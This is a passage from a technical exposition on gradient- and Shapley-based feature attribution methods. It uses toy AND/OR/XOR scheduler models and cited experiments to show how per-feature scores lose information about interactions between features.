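Two other methods pass the output backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and splits each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to activation times weight. In ReLU networks, its basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, as *Not Just a Black Box* proved, so it does not solve saturation. DeepLIFT instead divides up the output's difference from a baseline. In the OR scorer, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes z by −2 and o by −1, so DeepLIFT replaces ReLU's derivative of 0 with the ratio 1/2 and gives each feature 1/2. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is faster than Integrated Gradients and usually approximates it well, except in networks that multiply units together. However, DeepLIFT can give different results for two networks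 that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are equal for every input, but for the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

### Why gradients look noisy

Saliency maps of photographs are usually grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the object and background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network may rely on those scattered pixels, in which case the map is right, or the derivatives may change so quickly from one input to the next that their values at a single point mean little.

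To investigate the second explanation, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that a person could not distinguish from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. The OR scorer's gradient also changes abruptly near its bend. At (0.49, 0.5), the score is 0.99 and the gradient is (1, 1), while at (0.51, 0.5), the score is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). A large network has many bends, so a tiny change to the input can cross several of them.

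Their remedy, *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

Here M is the original map, n is the number of noisy copies, and each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. For OR at (0.5, 0.5), half of the noisy copies fall on each side of the bend, so the average gradient is about (1/2, 1/2).

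Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 random images and consistently found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They judged by eye because there was no correct map to compare against. Such judgements are poor evidence of faithfulness, as the crowd workers' preference for Grad-CAM showed.

SmoothGrad does not solve saturation either. For OR at (1, 1), the gradient stays zero unless the noise lowers q + c by more than 1, which happens in about 2 of every 10,000 copies when σ = 0.2. The noise also turns three-quarters of the copies of (1, 1) into impossible inputs, with a queue or channel value above the maximum of 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such out-of-range copies add noise of their own, which it estimates at up to 12.62%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes keeping the copies within the valid range.

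Another theory about the graininess is that irrelevant features get through the ReLU units and so acquire gradients. Kim and colleagues suspected this and proposed blocking the weaker signals during the backward pass, according to a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

### Is the noise an error or a property of the network?

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested whether the graininess comes from the network itself. They measured graininess by breaking each map into waves, from broad patches to pixel-by-pixel variation, and averaging the frequencies of the waves, weighted by their strength. This average, which they call the expected frequency, is high for a grainy map.

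They suspected the sharp bend in ReLU, so they trained networks that differed only in how sharp the bend was. They replaced ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)), a rounded version that approaches ReLU as β grows. They used standard sets of labelled images: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette. They trained from ten random starting points per dataset and averaged their measurements over 1,000 images. To compare networks of similar accuracy, they stopped training when validation accuracy reached 80% for Fashion-MNIST, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for Imagenette.

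On average, the expected frequency rose with β on all of these datasets. The table gives results for convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, with frequencies multiplied by 10,000. The "gap" is the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient.

| Method | ReLU network | Gap | Smooth network (β = 0.9) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
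| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Rounding the bend roughly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, leaving SmoothGrad almost nothing to remove. Since the researchers computed the gradient the same way each time, this is strong evidence that much of the graininess comes from these networks, not from an error in the explanation.

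Adding batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, also made the maps considerably grainier, so ReLU is not the only cause. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, ReLU made the maps slightly less grainy, with an expected frequency of 0.239 compared with 0.248 for a smoother function.

It is less clear whether the networks need the fine detail. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the accuracy limit, the smoother networks were less accurate, which suggests that the detail helps with classification. But the researchers also note that engineers have better ways of choosing starting weights for ReLU networks, which could explain some of the difference.

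These results support the objection that, if the graininess belongs to the network, a method that removes it may be describing a different function. SmoothGrad does describe a different function. As the number of noisy copies of an input grows, the average of their signed gradients approaches the exact gradient of a blurred function, whose output at each point is the average of f over noisy copies of that point.

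With σ = 1, the blurred version of the OR scorer gives the user at (1, 1) a score of 0.80 and a gradient of about (0.24, 0.24). OR itself already gives this user the maximum score of 1. An engineer who took the blurred version's gradient to be OR's would wrongly believe that a longer queue could still raise the user's score.

The gap in the table is only a rough measure of this problem because it compares how grainy two maps are. Two maps that highlight completely different pixels could have a gap of zero. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, which doesn't make it a good measure of contribution. Where practical, a better approach is to train a smoother network and use it for the actual decisions. Its plain gradient is easier to read and accurately describes the model in use, though the model may be less accurate.

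Blurring is still reasonable for some questions. A base station measures channel quality with some error, so an operator may want to know how the scheduler behaves on average over similar readings. SmoothGrad can show this if the noise resembles the real measurement errors. Smilkov and colleagues instead chose their noise level by how clear the maps looked.

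## How one score per feature loses the relation between features

For the user with a long queue and a good channel, Integrated Gradients gives AND, OR and SUM the same attributions. This coincidence is one case of a general argument:

1. A logical relation is a fact about outputs on several inputs. To tell AND from OR, for instance, an engineer has to know what happens to a user who meets only one condition.
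2. A gradient or an attribution gives one number per feature, at one input. Sarpong and Commey define attribution in this way, as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction among its features, and treat rules as a different kind of explanation.
3. Functions with different relations can share these numbers.
4. Therefore, the numbers do not determine the relation.

Even perfectly accurate scores are compatible with several relations between the features, so a reader who infers one relation from the scores is guessing.

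### Where the relation disappears

The four scorers prove that functions with different relations between features can have the same feature scores. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the user at (1, 1). The Shapley value, the formula behind SHAP, is computed by switching the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. Each feature's score is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders (two orders for two features).

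The table shows both calculations for q. The numbers for c are the same.

| Scorer | Derivative, first half of line | Derivative, second half | Integrated Gradients | Change if q goes first | Change if q goes second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| SUM | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

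Both methods compute the information that distinguishes the scorers, then lose it by averaging. Under AND, a long queue adds 1 if the channel is already good and nothing otherwise. Under OR, it adds 1 only if the channel is not already good. For this user, the long queue was therefore pivotal under AND but not under OR, yet its score is 1/2 in both cases.

Any other complete method that gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values would also fail to distinguish AND, OR and SUM. The two features are interchangeable in all four scorers, so their scores must be equal. By completeness, the scores must add up to 1 for AND, OR and SUM, so each feature gets 1/2 in all three.

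The same reasoning works for larger models. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* gives the Shapley value for a pure AND of several features as 1 divided by the number of features, so an AND of ten features gives each of them 0.1. When all ten features are present, a rule that requires at least one of them also gives each feature 0.1, as do rules that require at least two or at least seven.

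Two inputs to the same model can get the same scores for different reasons. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses a network that computes XOR to motivate scores for pairs of features. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives identical attributions when both features are off and when both are on. In the scheduler, these inputs are the idle user and the user who meets both conditions. An XOR rule refuses both users, and both get scores of (0, 0). The idle user's input matches the baseline, so there is nothing to attribute. For the other user, either condition alone would have earned the block, but together they cancel out. An engineer who saw only the scores would have no reason to look into this second refusal.

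### Gradients and ablation

Different functions can have the same plain gradient. At (1, 1), AND and the linear function q + c − 1 both have a value of 1 and a gradient of (1, 1). Only AND has an interaction between the features. In the linear function, a longer queue raises the score at the same rate whatever the channel.

Confusing these two functions is fairly harmless, because they give different scores only to the idle user, who gets 0 from AND and −1 from the linear function. If every user with a score above 0 gets a block, both functions assign the same blocks. Confusing OR with a scorer that gives everyone a 1 is worse. At (1, 1), both have a value of 1 and a gradient of (0, 0), but unlike OR, the constant scorer wastes spectrum by assigning blocks to idle users.

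Ablation does better on this example, because emptying the queue of the user at (1, 1) changes the score by a different amount under each of the four scorers. This variation is evidence about the relation between the features, but Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) treated it as a pitfall. They pointed out that removing a feature can have a small or large effect depending on whether it combines with the others through OR or AND. They valued completeness because it prevents such over- and under-counting, but a complete method also removes the evidence about the relation.

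With two binary features, the original output, the two ablated outputs and the output at the baseline make up the whole truth table, which lists the output for every combination of features. With three, ablating one feature at a time no longer covers every combination. Suppose one scorer requires at least one of three conditions, another requires at least two, and a user meets all three. Removing any single condition changes neither scorer's output, so both get ablation scores of (0, 0, 0).

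### What happens to the cross terms

A Taylor expansion shows where the information goes. It rewrites a smooth function near a chosen point as a sum of terms. Some involve only one feature, such as 3q or q². Others, called cross terms, multiply features together, such as qc, and these carry the interactions. ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its bend, but each scorer has a polynomial that gives the same outputs for the four possible users:

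| Scorer | Polynomial | q's own term at (1, 1) | Half of the cross term | Score of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | qc | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR | q + c − qc | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| SUM | q/2 + c/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| XOR | q + c − 2qc | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature its own term plus half of the cross term. The reader sees only the total, so they cannot tell how much came from the cross term.

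Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, proved results of this kind for fourteen methods. Gradient times input keeps only the first-order terms, in which a single feature appears to the first power, and drops the rest. For AND, the expansion around (1, 1) is

qc = (q + c − 1) + (1 − q)(1 − c).

The first bracket is the linear function with the same value and gradient as AND. Gradient times input uses only the slopes of that function and discards the last term, which distinguishes AND from the linear function.

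Methods that keep the cross terms have to divide them among the features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises a study room by computing 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. When all three are present, the output is 5. The Shapley value splits the cross term equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each. A network that added 3⅔ for a book and ⅔ for each of the other objects would have the same scores, even though a desk without a lamp adds nothing in the original network.

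This division meets all three principles that Deng and colleagues propose for a faithful attribution. Each feature receives all of its own effect, only the features in an interaction share it, and their shares add up to the full interaction. An attribution can therefore meet a demanding standard of faithfulness and still not show how the features are related.

The division is also partly a convention. Integrated Gradients splits a cross term according to the powers of its features, so x₁³x₂ goes three-quarters to x₁ and one-quarter to x₂, while the Shapley value splits it in half. In their 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues compare the two on the function x₁x₂² + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃² at the input (10, 2, 1):

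| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1,593.3 | 566.7 | 80.0 |
| Shapley value | 1,086.7 | 1,086.7 | 66.7 |

Both rows add up to the output of 2,240, but x₁ contributes almost three times as much as x₂ in one and the same amount in the other. The paper considers both reasonable. If the features are sums invested by partners, the larger investor may deserve more credit, whereas neighbouring pixels should probably share it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, likewise characterise attribution methods by how they distribute joint effects, and conclude that researchers need to decide on their goals before choosing a method.

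### Counting what the scores leave out

A model with ten binary features can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different inputs. Describing its behaviour relative to a baseline takes 1,023 numbers, one for each non-empty set of features that could be switched on. An attribution with one score per feature has ten numbers. Scoring every pair of features as well adds 45 more, for a total of 55.

The Shapley value is linear, so the scores of a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. A linear map from 1,023 dimensions onto 10 must send a 1,013-dimensional family of functions to the same ten scores. Without linearity, the difference in dimensions would not prove a loss, because a single real number with enough decimal places could encode all 1,023 values. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) describes a space of games with 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions and a solution with n numbers.

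Pair scores can fail in the same way when a relation involves more than two features. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a three-way XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, which hides the relation. Others are 1/4 or −1/4, which suggests pairwise relations that do not exist. The proof covers only this function, but the problem arises whenever the whole effect requires three or more features.

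Trained networks seem to use far fewer relations than are possible. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, divided images into a small number of parts and computed the strength of an AND and an OR relation for every possible set of parts. About 22 relations per image had a substantial effect for handwritten digits, and about 46 for small colour photographs. A list of 22 relations is short enough to read, but a reader still can't work out from the feature scores which 22 the network used.

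Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, acknowledged this problem from the start. In 2016, they gave the example of a molecule that binds to a site only if it has certain atoms *and* certain bonds between them. Importance scores, they wrote, "have no way to represent these interactions". They described this as a limitation of the task, shared by any technique that attributes an output to its input features.

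### Comparing scores across inputs

An engineer rarely has just one input, and scores from several inputs can reveal a relation that scores from one input hide. These are the Integrated Gradients scores of q and c for all four users, with the baseline at (0, 0):

| User (q, c) | AND | OR | SUM | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (1, 0) |
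| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1/2) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |

No two columns are the same. Under OR, the score of a long queue falls from 1 to 1/2 when the channel improves, although the queue hasn't changed. This proves that the features interact. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) shows that in a model that only adds, a feature's attribution depends only on its own value and its baseline. The paper also notes that the attributions for a single prediction cannot reveal an interaction. For example, if a model of bicycle rentals is more sensitive to wind on cold days, the attributions for one day don't show this.

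Comparing scores can therefore reveal interactions, but here the scores add little to what the scorer's outputs already show. By completeness, each pair of scores in the table adds up to the scorer's output, so the table already contains the truth table. An engineer could learn the same relation by running the scorer on the four users and ignoring the scores. With ten features, a full comparison takes 1,024 inputs, and a log of real traffic may not include the ones that matter.

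In real models, features with similar scores often relate to the rest of the input in different ways. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, labelled each feature by comparing its effect alone with its effect alongside the rest of the input. The other features could leave that effect unchanged, amplify it (as in AND), make it redundant (as in OR), switch it off or reverse it. Oh then looked for pairs of SHAP values from the same dataset that had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. In random forests trained on four datasets, between 45% and 57% of these pairs had different labels. In two predictions about wine, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but the other features left its effect unchanged in the first and amplified it in the second.

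Oh also trained a classifier to predict the label from the SHAP value. It was right 37% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most common label (47%). Splitting the SHAP value into a main part and an interaction part raised this to 76%, so richer sets of scores recover much of what a single score loses. The percentages depend on the thresholds that define the labels and on keeping only the 812 most clearly labelled of 3,360 cases.

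### Models that mostly add

If a model only adds up the contributions of its features, one score per feature loses no relation between them, and each score is exactly what its feature contributed. Some defenders of feature scores could reasonably argue that many practical models are nearly additive.

Oh's measurements give this reply limited support. Across six types of model, interactions were active for 78% to 90% of features and predictions in a dataset of Californian house prices, but for only 7% to 17% in datasets on incomes and on houses in Ames, Iowa. The low figures are probably partly due to the many columns in those two datasets that hardly affect any prediction. When measured by size, interactions made up 42% to 79% of the explained effect in all six datasets. That range is probably too high, because Oh's formula lets positive and negative effects cancel for features acting alone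 but not for interactions.

Averages can also hide strong interactions. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking by itself added about $7,800 on average. For smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, the other features made this effect $7,198 larger, and for smokers below 30 they made it $8,804 smaller. Treating smoking as a fixed addition to the bill would therefore be badly wrong for both groups.

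AND and SUM can have identical scores, so an engineer who wants to rely on additivity has to check it another way. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes one check, the Shapley residual, which measures how far a model departs from additivity. Computing the residual exactly for a language model's output vocabulary takes an impractical amount of computation.

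### Scores as rankings

Perhaps a score was only meant to rank features by importance. This defence concedes that scores lose the relation between features, but they often work as rankings. When Oh replaced the top-ranked features in the insurance model with values from other people, the predicted charges shifted by $8,027 on average using the SHAP ranking, compared with $5,075 using a random ranking.

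But interactions can also distort a ranking. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features that each average zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), all three features have a Shapley value of 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, but setting either x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers it by 2. The equal scores divide the credit correctly, but they are a misleading guide to which feature to change.

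*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are true-or-false functions in which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one on some input. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. The proof does not show how often trained models resemble these functions.

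### Interaction is not correlation

People sometimes call two features "related" because they interact in a model and sometimes because they are correlated in the data, but either can happen without the other. The AND scorer has an interaction even if queue length and channel quality are statistically independent, and SUM has none even if they always rise and fall together. Sundararajan and colleagues list correlation as a second limitation of attribution. When two features usually occur together, training may arbitrarily put the weight on either one, and the attributions will follow the weight.

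Two features can be redundant in the data without the model treating them as an OR, where either one is enough. For example, Oh found that models trained on two nearly identical features mainly used one copy. In one type of tree-based model, the second copy was inactive in 72% of cases.

Scores that measure how well features predict an outcome across a dataset can mix interactions between features with dependencies between them. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example of house prices. Longitude and latitude predict little separately but a lot together, because together they fix the location. Closeness to the ocean is useful by itself, but the coordinates can replace it. An ordinary importance score doesn't show that the coordinates predict more together or that they can replace closeness to the ocean.

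König and colleagues also constructed a case in which the effects of interaction and correlation cancel. In one dataset, the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and the features are independent. In the other, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both datasets, each feature alone explains half of the variation in the outcome, and the two together explain all of it. This is because the interaction in the second dataset adds exactly as much joint predictive power as the overlap between the features takes away. Measuring how well every subset of features predicts the outcome would therefore not reveal the interaction or the correlation.

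Correlation also matters to an engineer because it determines which users appear in the logs. Data tends to pile up for users with poor channels, so long queues and good channels may rarely occur together. In an extreme case, every user in the log would meet exactly one of the two conditions. OR and XOR would then both give every logged user a block, with identical scores. The engineer could tell the two schedulers apart only by making up a user who meets both conditions and running the model on it.

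## What tests and theorems show about feature scores

The four scorers are small enough to check by hand, but nobody has a list of correct scores for a trained network, so researchers test scores in other ways. Some have damaged a network to see whether its saliency maps change, and others have trained networks on tasks whose logic they wrote themselves. Two theorems also limit what people can infer from scores, even for models without interactions.

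### Randomising the network

If a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

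Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. It works like the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In maps of a bird photograph, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The sizes of the scores also stayed correlated with the originals, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person who looked only at brightness would have trouble telling the trained network from the randomised one.

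Much of this likeness comes from the picture itself. With a black baseline, both methods give every black pixel a score of 0, so even random derivatives produce a picture of a white digit on a black background. Plain gradients can also pick out shapes when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, in which the derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout an area of even brightness but differs along an edge, so the edge stands out. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

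Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute part of the verdict. When a digit is the only thing in a picture, a trained network and an untrained one may both respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps could be correct for both. They designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. In another, they combined two small photographs and trained a network to label only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps looked different from those of an untrained network. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that a method can fail on one task and pass on another.

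Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a map that doesn't depend on the model cannot explain it. They worry that the test, when done carefully, may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticised the layer-by-layer procedure. But researchers continue to use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising an image classifier greatly changed its maps, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

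That interpretation is too strong, because passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM passes, but in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment it highlighted the strip of the image that could not affect the output. A method can also respond to random weights but miss a meaningful change in them. For example, the AND and OR scorers have the same architecture but different weights, and Integrated Gradients gives the same feature scores under each for the user who meets both conditions.

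### Networks trained on AND, OR and XOR

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) tested scores on tasks with known logic, called ANDOR datasets. In the typical dataset, some inputs go into an AND gate, some into an OR gate and some into an XOR gate, which is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. A final gate combines the results into a single true or false. The remaining inputs go into no gate, so they don't affect the correct answer.

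They used seven settings:

- One gate of each type, with two inputs per gate
- The same, with three inputs per gate
- The same as the first, but each input can take four values, two of which count as true
- Two gates of the same type, with separate settings for AND, OR and XOR
- A single gate with four inputs

Schwenke and Atzmueller combined each setting with three types of final gate to make 21 datasets. They generated every possible input for each dataset and trained two architectures, a convolutional network and a transformer, in four configurations each. They compared 14 scoring methods, some of which work with only one of the architectures. They trained 404,880 networks in total, including those retrained for later checks. About three-quarters of the original networks reached 100% accuracy, and the main results cover only those.

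Schwenke and Atzmueller compared each input's score with that of the highest-scoring irrelevant input in the same sample. They expected every input needed for the answer to score higher. They did not use a score of 0 as the cutoff for irrelevance because many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores above 0, and the amounts varied from sample to sample.

Which inputs are needed depends on the gate and its output. A true AND needs all of its inputs, but a false AND needs only one false input. A true OR needs only one true input, but a false OR needs all of its inputs. A true XOR needs all of its inputs. A false XOR needs two true inputs or, if none are true, all of its inputs.

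Methods also differ in what a negative score means. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried leaving negative scores unchanged, replacing them with 0, and taking their absolute values. For each method, they kept the option that led to the fewest failures, so a poor choice among the three does not explain the results.

The table shows seven of the methods. Each percentage is the average of the rates for true and false outputs, so that the more common output does not dominate.

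| Method | Samples in which a needed input scored below an irrelevant one | Relevant inputs that scored below an irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26.37% | 21.52% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 27.62% | 22.11% |
| DeepLIFT | 32.22% | 26.10% |
| KernelSHAP | 45.16% | 35.79% |
| Grad-CAM | 46.48% | 38.94% |
| Attention | 48.07% | 42.55% |
| LRP for transformers, with a summary token | 53.00% | 43.86% |

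KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by running the model with different sets of features masked. Attention uses the weights that a transformer applies when combining its inputs. The last method adds an extra input to the transformer and uses it to compute one score per original input.

Integrated Gradients did best of the 14 methods, but it still ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one in about a quarter of samples, on networks that made no mistakes. Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the randomisation tests, came second, well ahead of Grad-CAM, which had passed them, so a method's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on another.

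Most methods missed needed inputs more often when the output required all of a gate's inputs than when any one of them was enough. The logic may not be the cause, because the outputs that require all inputs are also rarer, and Schwenke and Atzmueller found that methods tended to do worse on rarer outputs. Grad-CAM, by contrast, had more trouble when any one input was enough.

### XOR and pooled scores

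All the methods performed poorly in settings with XOR gates. Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that a simple explanation of an XOR with n inputs needs scores for groups of n inputs. Feature permutation shuffles a feature's values between samples and records how the output changes. It had the best average rank on the datasets with only XOR gates, but this only means that it did better than the other methods.

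They also tested whether pooling scores over many samples makes them more informative. For each class, they computed the average score that each value received at each position. To classify a new input, they added up the averages for its values and chose the class with the highest total relative to the maximum possible. The network had two possible outputs, so guessing at random would match it half the time. This procedure matched it 50.07% of the time with Integrated Gradients, 66.96% with Grad-CAM, and 69.17% with the best of the 14 methods.

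Pooling by *pairs* of values worked better for every method. This is possible even for methods that give only one score per feature, by averaging an input's score over the samples where another input has a particular value. Agreement rose to 63.36% for Integrated Gradients, 74.62% for Grad-CAM and 76.48% for attention. This is good evidence that scores from many samples contain information about relations that a single sample's scores lack, although pooling recovers only part of it.

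Integrated Gradients had the fewest failures within single samples but was among the worst when pooled by single values. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that its scores are not comparable between samples.

They argue that the trouble with XOR may matter little in practice. To recognise an object in an image, a model detects a combination of parts (AND), each of which can take many forms (OR). One object rarely excludes another, since an image with a dog in it can also contain a cat. They suggest this could explain why SHAP and feature permutation are popular despite their failures. KernelSHAP had the second-best average rank, after Integrated Gradients, on datasets that combined AND and OR.

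This argument is plausible for images, but the ANDOR experiments did not measure how often XOR occurs in real tasks. The argument is less reassuring for allocation models, where giving capacity to one user often means denying it to another. Such exclusion is not always an XOR, but it does mean that a feature can help in one situation and hurt in another.

### What hidden inputs give away

A popular way to test scores is to hide the low-scoring inputs, train a new network on the rest, and check whether it still answers correctly. Schwenke and Atzmueller hid every input that scored no higher than the yardstick, then compared the new network's accuracy with what someone could work out from the visible inputs by logic alone.

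The new networks were too accurate, exceeding the logical result by 22 percentage points for Integrated Gradients and by 54 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Some of this gap could come from good guessing, since an AND with two hidden inputs, for example, is probably false. After allowing for such guesses, the gap was still between 4 and 21 points, depending on the method.

The likely explanation is that the pattern of hidden inputs reveals the answer. Suppose a scoring method hides channel quality only for users whom the scheduler refuses. A new network could then learn to refuse anyone whose channel quality is hidden, without learning how channel quality affects the decision. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the original network needed the visible inputs.

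### Are these expectations fair?

The test is strict, because a sample counts as a failure if even one irrelevant input has a high score. If a sample had two needed inputs and two irrelevant ones, random scores would fail five times out of six. The chance level varies with the dataset and the output, but failure rates of 26% to 53% suggest that the scores contain information about which inputs matter.

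An input that is irrelevant to the task can also still affect the network's output. Perfect accuracy only requires every output to fall on the correct side of a cut-off. If changing an irrelevant input moves an output from 0.9 to 0.8, the answer may stay the same, but a faithful attribution should give that input some of the credit. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this. They found that the scores of relevant and irrelevant inputs were often correlated, which they think may reflect the network's internal workings. They also found that random forests gave irrelevant inputs fairly high importance on the smaller datasets, and could not identify why.

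With XOR, the expectation can conflict with what a score is supposed to measure. For the user who meets both of the XOR scorer's conditions, Integrated Gradients correctly scores both conditions 0, but Schwenke and Atzmueller would count both as needed. An irrelevant input would also score 0, and a tiny numerical error could rank it above both conditions.

The experiments therefore cannot distinguish a faulty score from a network that relies slightly on irrelevant inputs, which makes them an imperfect test of faithfulness. They are a much fairer test of how people use scores. People looking at a heatmap usually assume that the brightest features include everything the decision needed, and the results are strong evidence that this assumption is unsafe, even on small tasks where the network is perfectly accurate.

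### A theorem about changing one feature

People often use scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two popular kinds of score, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, may do no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

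The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The method must be complete, with the average output taking the place of the baseline output if there are several baselines. It must also be linear, which has a narrow meaning here. If a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, then each feature's score must depend only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

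1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
2. The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour of interest near the input, it contains models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now choose two behaviours near the input, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls". Someone sees only the scores and has to decide between them, perhaps with the help of a coin. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with the first behaviour, and let the sensitivity be the same for the second. The theorem is

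specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The scores cannot guarantee any improvement over chance, because tossing a fair coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2 each, which already meets this limit.

The idea of the proof is to build two models with opposite behaviours and the same score. Take two schedulers that use only the queue length x, which runs from 0 to 1:

- A(x) = x
- B(x) = 1.5x − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.4)

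| Queue length | 0 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.5 (the user) | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Output of B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 for the user, so any complete method must give the queue a score of 0.5 under both. But a slightly longer queue raises the output of A and lowers that of B. A decision rule receives the same score in both cases, so if it answers "rises" with probability p for A, it must do the same for B. It is then right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, which add up to 1.

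Bilodeau and colleagues extend this construction to any two behaviours and any baseline that meets the first assumption. They fix the model's behaviour near the input and change the function's slope farther from it until the score has the value they want. They add a separate function for each additional feature, and linearity keeps the scores from affecting one another.

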